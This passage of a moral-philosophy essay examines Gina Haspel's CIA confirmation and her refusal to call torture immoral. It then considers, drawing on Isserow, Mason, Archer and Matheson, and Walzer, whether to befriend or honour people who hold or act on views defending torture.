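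Senator John McCain, a member of Trump's party, issued a statement that evening. His captors had tortured him when he was a prisoner of war in Vietnam, and he had led efforts to end the CIA's programme. He called Haspel "a patriot who loves our country". He said he knew that the people who used and approved the methods had wanted to protect Americans, and he appreciated their dilemma. But he found her role disturbing, and said, "Her refusal to acknowledge torture's immorality is disqualifying."

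Five days later, Haspel (2018) wrote to Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the committee. With hindsight, she said, the programme "is not one the CIA should have undertaken", because it had damaged the agency's officers and America's standing in the world. She still would not condemn those who had made the decisions, and did not call the programme immoral. Among other questions, Senator Dianne Feinstein had asked Haspel whether the techniques were immoral, yes or no. The written answer, which Feinstein received the same day, only refers back to Haspel's statements to Warner (Haspel, 2018, *Questions for the Record*).

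The Senate confirmed Haspel on 17 May by 54 to 45. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Confirms Gina Haspel As CIA Director After Rocky Nomination Process* (2018) reports that six Democrats joined most Republicans in voting for her. McCain was too ill to vote.

McCain objected to giving Haspel this job, but he did not say that she was a bad person, and much of what he said suggests that he thought well of her. She had asked senators to rely on her refusal to do anything she thought immoral, so they needed to know what she thought immoral. She also offered a legal safeguard, saying in her written answers that she would disobey a presidential order to waterboard a detainee because the law now clearly prohibited it. But she also wrote that the Justice Department had reviewed the original programme and found it legal. If government lawyers approved something similar again, a director's own moral judgement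 might be the only remaining safeguard.

Haspel's supporters could reply that someone can decline to call something immoral without thinking it permissible. She may have had moral objections that she was unwilling to express in front of former colleagues. She seems to have taken Harris's question about the techniques as a question about the people who used them, and she defended those people. She could have answered without condemning them, as McCain did in his statement when he called torture immoral but credited the same people with good motives.

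Her letter would not satisfy Walzer. In it she regrets what the programme did to CIA officers and to the country's reputation, but she does not mention the detainees. Physicians for Human Rights also complained, in *Haspel’s 11th-Hour Regrets About CIA Torture Program Grossly Inadequate*, that she had refused to acknowledge her own part in managing the programme. But senators might not have learned much from a more remorseful letter either. As CBS News noted, Warner had not yet announced how he would vote, so she had an obvious reason to write what he wanted to read.

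McCain probably cared about more than how Haspel would treat prisoners. CNN reported that in 2017 he had opposed making Steven Bradbury the chief lawyer of the Department of Transportation, a job that didn't involve prisoners, because Bradbury had been involved in the legal memos that justified waterboarding. McCain may have thought that a government shows what it is willing to overlook when it promotes such people, whatever their new duties are.

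### Remaining friends

Most of us will never vote on a CIA director, but we do have to decide how to treat friends whose moral views shock us. In "On Having Bad Persons as Friends" (2018), the philosopher Jessica Isserow considers what could be wrong with befriending a bad person. We might be giving him something he doesn't deserve, helping him to do wrong or putting ourselves at risk. She finds none of these explanations fully satisfying and suggests that the fault lies in our moral priorities. A man who enjoys his friend's company just as much after learning that the friend tortures prisoners seems to care too little about the prisoners.

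In "What's Bad about Friendship with Bad People?" (2021), Cathy Mason argues that friends take each other's beliefs and concerns seriously and are open to seeing things as the other does. Friendship with a seriously bad person therefore means being open to an outlook that nobody should take seriously.

Neither argument gives Martin much reason to drop Ruth. She has no victims he would be ignoring by staying her friend. He does take her view of the captive seriously, but they share nearly all their other moral views, and he is as likely to influence her as she is him. If she began to enjoy stories about interrogations, or to make excuses for guards who beat prisoners, he would have more reason to worry. Even then, he might do more good by staying and arguing with her, since she is more likely to listen to a friend than to a critic. He could also remain her friend but vote against her if she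 ran for a post with power over prisoners.

A former prisoner might not want to be Ruth's friend, and he wouldn't need to show that she is a bad person to justify this. Nobody owes friendship to every good person. He may find it unbearable to have dinner with someone who thinks that what happened to him could be right in other circumstances.

### Giving someone a medal

Honours are more public than friendship. In "When Artists Fall" (2019), Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson discuss artists who have behaved immorally. They argue that honouring people marks them out as deserving admiration. Honouring these artists can therefore seem to condone what they did, and it can also give their word undue weight and make it harder for their victims to speak.

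These reasons weigh heavily against honouring a torturer, but they barely apply to Ruth. If her town gave her an award for running a food bank, it would not be taking a position on torture, and her opinion has no victims for the award to silence. An award for defending human rights would be different, because the judges would be recommending her judgement on a subject she may be wrong about. Giving Martin an award for the same work would be just as awkward if his absolutism turned out to be the mistake.

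It is harder to know what to do about an official who saves a city by torturing someone. Walzer says that if we could enforce moral rules against such people, we would honour them for the good they had done and punish them for the bad. But the official found the bomb by torturing the captive, so a medal for finding it would also reward the torture. Walzer also admits that there is usually nobody to carry out the punishment, so the official would probably receive the medal and go unpunished.
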